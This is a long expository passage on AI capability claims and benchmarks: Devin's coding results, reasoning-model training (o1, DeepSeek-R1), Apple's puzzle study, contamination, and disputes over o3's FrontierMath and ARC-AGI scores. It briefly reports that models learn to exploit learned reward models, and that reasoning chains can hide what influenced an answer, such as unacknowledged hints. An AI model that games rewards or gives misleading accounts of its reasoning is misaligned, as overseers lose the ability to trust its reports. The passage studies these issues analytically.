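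Cognition's most precise claim for Devin was a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which systems fix reported problems in real software. The best earlier results were 1.96% without help finding the right files and 4.80% with it. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explained that Devin was tested on 570 randomly chosen tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, and solved 79. The 95% interval is roughly 11% to 17%, so luck can't explain the lead. But the earlier models had written each fix in a single attempt, while Devin could run its code and try again. Within three weeks, researchers at Princeton University released SWE-agent, an open-source agent that used GPT-4 and scored about 12% on the full benchmark. Their result makes Cognition's score believable and suggests that much of the gain came from letting the model use tools and try again.

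The Upwork demonstration was much less accurate. Cognition said its video showed Devin making money from "messy Upwork tasks". In April 2024, Carl Brown, an experienced programmer, compared the video with the original job. The customer had wanted instructions for running an existing image-recognition program on a rented server, and Devin did not deliver them. Some of the errors it fixed on screen were in code it had written. According to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*, Brown did the job in 36 minutes, while Devin worked for six hours without completing it. An agent's unattended hours do cost a customer less than a programmer's.

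Most programmers couldn't try Devin until it went on general sale in December 2024. *Testing Devin* (2024), by an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, describes giving it ten tasks on a chat application, for a total of $212. Devin fully succeeded at only the simplest task and partly succeeded at one other.

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reported a similar result from 20 tasks at the research company Answer.AI: 14 failures, three inconclusive results and three successes. Devin's first task was to copy data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation, guided the user through the settings and produced a working program in about an hour, with only a few minutes of the user's time. It also built a tool for tracking the positions of planets, which a team member requested from a phone. The third success was a set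 of research notes with code that was not entirely correct.

Failed attempts often took more time than successful ones would have saved. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. When the team asked for a setup that a hosting service doesn't support, Devin worked on it for more than a day and invented features that didn't exist. In terms of the error formula, it rarely noticed its mistakes. The team also couldn't predict which tasks would succeed, so they had to check everything.

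Devin completed three of the 20 tasks, a success rate of 15% with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 36%. The team chose and graded the tasks, and several involved its own unusual programming tools, which probably made them harder for Devin. Still, the result is close to Cognition's own published benchmark score of 13.86%, which already meant that Devin failed about six tasks in seven. That score was a real advance for an AI system, but very poor for a product described as a software engineer.

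The Liquid AI engineer was more positive by April 2025. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) likens using Devin to giving each engineer three to five interns and calls $500 a month a good investment, but adds that such systems still fail when a task becomes slightly more complex. Cognition's *Devin annual performance review 2025* reported that customers' acceptance rate for Devin's proposed changes had doubled over the year. Part of that increase could come from customers learning which tasks to give it.

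### Devin and the 862-bit number

On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, announced on X that he had factored RSA-260. Cook (2026) noted in *New RSA number factored* that the number has 260 digits, or 862 bits. It is the product of two large primes and comes from a list that a security company published in 1991 as a challenge. The difficulty of finding such primes protects much encrypted communication. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the previous record in 2020 with a 250-digit number, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as that number (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

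Anyone could check Lu's result with a single division, but his use of AI was not clear at first. He said he had used "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American reported that he had apparently not used AI. His technical account disclosed the use of AI six days later. According to kjfriedo's summary on the Czech website Root.cz, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Devin agents had helped write and speed up code for graphics processors (GPUs), tune the settings and organise the runs.

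Lu used an existing method, the general number field sieve, which is the standard algorithm for numbers of this size, and heavily modified an open-source program for it. The computation first collected 8.3 billion distinct numerical relations, then solved a system of equations with about 656 million rows to find the factors. It used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth an estimated $414,000, but finished in about two weeks because many processors ran at once. Lu estimated that the new code made the collecting stage about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method.

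This was far beyond what Devin had managed at Answer.AI, though the conditions also favoured it. An expert directed the work, and the agents could measure whether a change made the program faster and check whether its output was still correct, which makes errors easier to notice and repair. The factors prove that the computation worked, but not how much of the improvement came from Devin. Measuring that would require a comparison with a similar team working without agents. Lu also works for the company that sells Devin.

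Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that a researcher at Anthropic had used Claude and idle GPUs to factor an 896-bit number, breaking the record set with RSA-260 16 days earlier. Ordinary computers still cannot factor the 2,048-bit numbers common in current encryption.

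## How reasoning models work and what they changed

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps, and often go back over them, before stating a result. This means they can correct a wrong step within a single answer, much as an agent can recover from a mistake it notices in time. The method grew out of a simple discovery about prompts.

### Showing the working

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that a model solved more word problems when the examples in its prompt included the written steps to the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. One problem described a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the examples gave only answers, the model replied 27. When they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

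Eight worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, OpenAI's set of school word problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters did not benefit, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. The examples also helped little on problems that needed only one step.

The researchers then tested why writing out steps helped. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no useful text. In another, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did much better than ordinary prompting. The content of the steps therefore seems to matter, and the steps have to come before the answer so that the model can use them to predict it.

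A single chain of thought can still go wrong early. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed sampling up to 40 chains for each question and taking the most common final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The vote can pick the right answer even when most of the chains get it wrong. Suppose a model finds the right answer 30% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over seven wrong answers. In 40 tries, the right answer should appear about 12 times and each wrong one about 4 times. But if one wrong answer turns up 40% of the time, voting is less likely to give the right answer than a single try.

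### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that the company had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning had rewarded answers that people liked, while o1 learned in training to correct mistakes, break down hard steps and try another approach when one failed.

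OpenAI's main evidence was a pair of charts for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong school students. Accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more test-time compute. The charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute.

On the 2024 AIME math contest, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem and 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers. It reached 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 answers. OpenAI said the 93% score would place o1 among the top 500 students in the country, but students submit only one answer per problem.

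OpenAI did not publish the problems it trained o1 on, the reward it used or the model's size. It also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Outsiders could test o1 but not study how OpenAI made it.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as o1 in mathematics, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate.

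For each training problem, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A grading program rewarded each answer for being correct and separately for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. The program compared mathematical answers with a key and ran code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade these answers, because a model can learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

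The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

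Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not taught it to reconsider its work in this way, but the habits came partly from the underlying model's training data, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers by OpenAI's models.

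R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and added a reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the good ones and mixed them with other material such as writing tasks. It used this collection of about 800,000 examples for further fine-tuning.
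4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which combined checkable answers with reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, R1-Zero and R1 together cost about $294,000 to train. That figure excludes pretraining the base model, a much larger job.

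### Where the scores rose

DeepSeek's chatbot V3 and its reasoning model R1 share the same base model, so comparing them shows fairly clearly what the new training added. The table also gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o and o1. Scores are percentages for one answer per question, except for Codeforces, where they are percentiles among human competitors.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
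| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 74.4 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 11 | 89 | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 50.6 | 77.3 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 88.0 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | – | – | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | – | – | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | – | – | 86.1 | 83.3 |

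The gains were largest in contest mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Gains in science varied by subject, with o1 scoring 33 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond's physics questions but only 8 points higher on biology. MMLU scores had little room left to improve. Software repair improved less than contest programming, and DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because checking each attempt took too long.

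People who compared answers without knowing their source preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on abstract visual puzzles, tested o1 and found only modest scores, but OpenAI's next model, o3, did far better.

Contamination can't explain the mathematical gains. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared ten consecutive words with a test question, and acknowledged that this would miss paraphrases. But it also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 3.3 for V3 and 6.2 for human participants.

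It is harder to tell whether the training gave models new abilities or made existing ones more dependable. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its tries has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries, a measure called pass@64. Training that raises the 5% to 80% hardly changes pass@64, but it matters a lot to a user who sees only one answer. Apple researchers found that ordinary models matched reasoning models' pass@k on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when both could generate the same amount of text, but the reasoning models kept a lead on the AIME.

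Voting can't close that gap either. A vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Even if reinforcement learning mostly brings out solutions that a base model could occasionally find, it works far better than repeatedly sampling an ordinary model.

### Apple's puzzles

The Apple researchers published these comparisons in June 2025 as part of a more critical study. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted tests whose difficulty they could adjust and whose every step they could check, so they used four puzzles:

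- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forward.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present.
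- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, used puzzles to compare reasoning models with ordinary ones. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 against its ordinary model V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and generated less text. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero.

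Two other results seemed more damaging. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, they still failed at about the same difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not develop general problem-solving skills and might be near a fundamental barrier.

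A small, constant error rate could produce the sudden collapse in Tower of Hanoi scores, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.3% of the time would score about the same, and it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles and 0.1% of ten-disk ones. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less, but it weakens the case that they hit a special barrier.

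### The objections and the later tests

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the models had reached the limits of the test rather than of their reasoning. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Its strongest objection concerned River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted failures on these unsolvable cases against the models. They later removed the cases, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs on, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

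Lawsen also made a much weaker argument, that long solutions strained the models' output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models were allowed 64,000. In a corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. Some did write that they were stopping to keep the answer short. But Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, so the models were making real mistakes.

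For the last objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They almost always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the standard solution is probably in the training data and that they wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself. Someone who needs the puzzle solved is better off having the model write a program, but writing a well-known program is weak evidence that the model can carry out the steps accurately. The Apple study also has no human baseline, and few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

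Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To stay within the output limit, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving back and forth without getting closer to a solution. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found that making one move at a time in a simulated puzzle did not prevent performance from collapsing.

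On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved most of the solvable versions, including one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. That version takes many moves but is easy, because a boat that size allows many safe ways to cross. Gemini had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. It had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat that holds two, where the models in Apple's study had started to fail. That failure was therefore specific to the models Apple tested, not a limit of reasoning models in general.

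The 2025 puzzle results showed that models of that time made slips in long procedures but did not support the broader claim of a fundamental barrier.

### Gains that disappeared in reruns

DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train smaller models, a method called distillation. Many research groups then tried to improve these smaller models with their own reinforcement learning, and some reported large gains.

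*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many of these models under the same conditions. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Changing the hardware moved some scores by up to 8 points. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times on the smallest tests and averaged the results.

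Most of the claimed gains for the distilled models disappeared. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME. The three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, which was not a significant improvement. Two other models improved somewhat on the 2024 AIME but not significantly on the 2025 one, a sign that their developers had tuned them to the older test. Only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME, improved clearly across the tests.

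Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not already learned from R1, although it usually gave smaller gains than ordinary instruction tuning. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning from larger models gave the most reliable gains. OpenThinker2, a model trained this way, averaged 41.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.3% for the model it started from.

Hochlehnert and colleagues focused on models much smaller than o1 and R1, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning failed for those two. Some of the successful fine-tuning relied on reasoning that R1 had learned to write through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had also found that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for a smaller model. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after distillation, while one of the same size scored 47.0% after its own reinforcement learning.

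### Why random rewards seemed to work

Other studies in 2025 reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics even when the training rewarded answers at random. If so, it is very unlikely that the models were learning to reason from those rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this effect to contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%, so it had evidently memorised much of MATH-500 and was not just good at guessing how a problem would continue.

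The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, training with correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from the model adjusting to the test's prompt format. The study discredits some published gains but supports the basic method, because accurate rewards still helped on problems the model could not have memorized.

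### Do the written steps show how the model got its answer?

R1-Zero's training rewarded correct answers in the right format, regardless of the steps in between, so a model trained this way can learn to write steps that help it answer correctly without learning to report everything that influenced its answer.

Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several such studies. In one, Cornish and Rogers gave R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Another study, which tested only one kind of hint, found that three reasoning models, including R1, disclosed the hint's influence much more often than ordinary models did.

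The written steps are therefore useful but incomplete evidence. A reader can check a proof or calculation without knowing how the model found it. But the model may have relied on a leaked answer even if the steps don't mention one.

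## The o3 announcement and the independent reruns

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of a reasoning model whose scores depended on how much test-time compute it used. OpenAI announced it on December 20, 2024, with record results in advanced mathematics and on visual puzzles that earlier language models had failed to solve. When the company released o3 in April 2025, outside testers measured much lower scores on both.

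### The 25% on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. The answers are numbers or formulas that a program can check. Earlier models had solved at most 2% of the problems, and OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2%.

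BusinessGhana quoted OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI tested the released model in April and measured about 10%. The standard error is about 3.2 points for OpenAI's score and about 1.8 for Epoch AI's, which gives 3.7 for the difference between them. The 15-point gap is roughly four times that, so chance can't explain it.

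Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more test-time compute or a different set of problems. OpenAI gave a fourth reason, that it had changed the model.

The difference in problem sets can't account for the whole gap. OpenAI used an early version with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used one with 290. In Epoch AI's test, o3 solved about 29 problems. If the larger set includes the smaller one, and all 29 were among the original 180, its score on those would still be only about 16%.

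The change of model probably mattered. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use. But o3-mini, a smaller model, showed a similar gap. When OpenAI released it in January 2025, the company reported a FrontierMath score of 32% with high reasoning effort and a Python tool. Epoch AI measured 11%, although its test also lets models run Python. OpenAI published the 32% at the release, so a later change of model is unlikely to explain the gap. The extra problems can't explain it either, because by the same reasoning o3-mini's score on the original set would be at most 18%.

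More compute is the best-supported explanation. OpenAI's December chart also gave a lower figure for o3, which BusinessGhana noted matched Epoch AI's result. OpenAI had therefore seen both scores before it released the model. Epoch AI's token limit may also have lowered o3's score. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out, so o3 would have had about 100,000.

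Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the harness's effect from that of extra compute, because a harness that retries or compares several answers also uses more compute. The 25% was not false, and Chen had mentioned the special settings, but he compared it with the scores of "all offerings out there", which were products people could already use. The fair comparison for a product was 10% against 2%, which is still a fivefold improvement.

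### Who owned the problems

The paper that introduced FrontierMath did not mention OpenAI at first. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a footnote to the paper's fifth update, on the day o3 was announced. Many of the mathematicians who worked on the benchmark had not known that OpenAI was involved.

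In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

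Epoch AI admitted that it had communicated poorly. It needed OpenAI's permission to name the company in public, but the contract did not prevent it from telling the contributors that an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the organization should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

OpenAI had also promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the held-out set. That set was still unfinished a month after the announcement. OpenAI could have gained from its access without training on the problems, for example by adjusting a harness until it did well on them.

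Later results show no sign that access raised OpenAI's scores, though they come from a different model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 especially hard problems Epoch AI added in 2025. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of them. GPT-5 Pro solved three of those 28 (11%) and five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) at least once. The numbers are small, but if the model had memorised solutions, it should have done better on the 28.

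### Errors in the test and scores near 100%

FrontierMath also contained faulty problems that nobody noticed during the dispute over o3. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version of June 12, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it fixed 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

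The errors were in problems that both sides used, so they don't explain the gap between 25% and 10%, but they did limit how high any model could score. If a third of the problems were faulty or had wrong answers, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 article arguing that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of models at the time.

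On the corrected version, the best models have nearly exhausted the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, gives these scores for Tier 4, the hardest part:

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |

Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6% means solving 40 of them. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems and solutions. Anthropic does not, yet its Claude models also solve most of the problems, so privileged access can't be the main reason for such high scores. The doubts about o3's 25% now matter only for the historical record, because released models score far higher on harder problems.

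### The ARC-AGI scores and their price

The second result OpenAI announced for o3 was on ARC-AGI, a test devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Memorised facts are of little use in solving them. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the test.

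ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, did its own evaluation of o3 on 100 puzzles that were not public. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gave scores of 75.7% when o3 made six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% when it made 1,024. The second run used about 170 times as much compute and scored about 12 points higher. The extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer ones, since an attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs.

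The cost was uncertain because o3 had no price yet. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original cost of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, with six attempts per puzzle. The cost of the larger run was undisclosed. ARC Prize later recalculated the costs of the non-public test using the price of o3-pro, a more expensive version, and got about $26 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 per puzzle for the larger. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

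OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Developers are allowed to do this, and the test used different puzzles, so it isn't contamination in the usual sense. But the test was supposed to measure how well a system adapts to something new, and o3 had already been trained on the format. ARC Prize did not test a version without this training, so nobody knows how much it helped.

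ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes the retest of the released o3 model. ARC Prize also tested the model on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from March 2025.

| Version of o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| December preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | – |
| December preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | – |
| Released model, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| Released model, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |

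OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had announced and had less compute available. It had tuned the released model for use in products and had not trained it directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize could not separate the effects of these changes.

The retest also didn't establish the best score the released model could reach. At high effort, o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 older puzzles and got 82% of those right. Its score on all 100 could therefore have been anywhere from 30%, if it had failed the other 63, to 93%, if it had solved them. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 finished first tended to be easier.

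The December scores on ARC-AGI, unlike those on FrontierMath, came from an independent evaluation. Customers still couldn't get the same performance, because the evaluators had tested a version that OpenAI did not release.

### ARC-AGI-2, from 3% to 95.8%

In December 2024, ARC Prize expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a great deal of compute, and a smart person to score over 95%. The released o3 scored 2.9%. Later models closed the gap with people. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November.

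Small systems improved as well. ARC Prize runs a yearly contest in which programs must work on limited hardware and without internet access, so they can't query a large commercial model or send the puzzles to its developer. The 2025 winner scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the next winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize.

Frieder (2026), one of the entrants, explained how such a system works in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. It used an open-weight model, compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several agents separately wrote and tested programs that might turn one grid into the other, and another agent inspected and revised their solutions. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard in a 12-hour run. In December 2024, a similar score on the easier ARC-AGI-1 required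 $456,000 of computation at the later price.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the question of memory

In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the single puzzles with small games. An agent gets no instructions and must discover the rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people. Early results were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

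In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI objected to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a rerun that kept the reasoning from earlier moves and summarised old material when the conversation grew too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the score rose to 38.3%, but OpenAI used the public games, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the July scores.

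Chollet largely accepted the argument. He ruled out harnesses that developers build for the benchmark, but allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided developers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one from each of two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, uses the developer's own features for keeping earlier reasoning.

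| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. But Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness, so which model is "best" depends on the harness.

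ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness matters. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Under the standard harness, it scored only 62.7% at the highest reasoning effort. Its best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best standard run.

Some early reports compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from OpenAI's own harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's launch table similarly put the 99.9% beside Claude Opus 5's 30.2% and disclosed OpenAI's harness in a footnote.

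The adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is harder to beat because it excludes people who gave up or failed.

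The standard harness helps in comparing developers because every model works under the same conditions. ARC Prize does not treat either score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Eight GPQA scores that held up

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond scores with developers' scores for eight models, the best it had tested from each developer, and found no significant difference for any of them. This is evidence against concluding from the o3 reruns that developers' scores are generally too high. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

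| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

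All the differences are within one standard error. Even Llama 4 Maverick passed, although Meta had advertised it using a different version's rating on the voting site.

Developers have less room to use special settings on GPQA-Diamond than on FrontierMath. Its questions are also public, so outsiders could easily expose a greatly inflated score.

A modest exaggeration could still have gone undetected. Suppose a developer's score is 2 points too high and the standard error is 2.5 points. Random error would have to add another 2.9 points to make the difference significant, which would happen only about one time in eight. If all seven developers that published their own scores had exaggerated by 2 points, there would be about a 40% chance that none of the differences was significant.

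Six of the seven published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and across all seven the published scores average 1.1 points higher. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1 point. The results are therefore compatible with an average exaggeration of anywhere from zero to about 3 points, but not with one close to the 15-point gap on FrontierMath.

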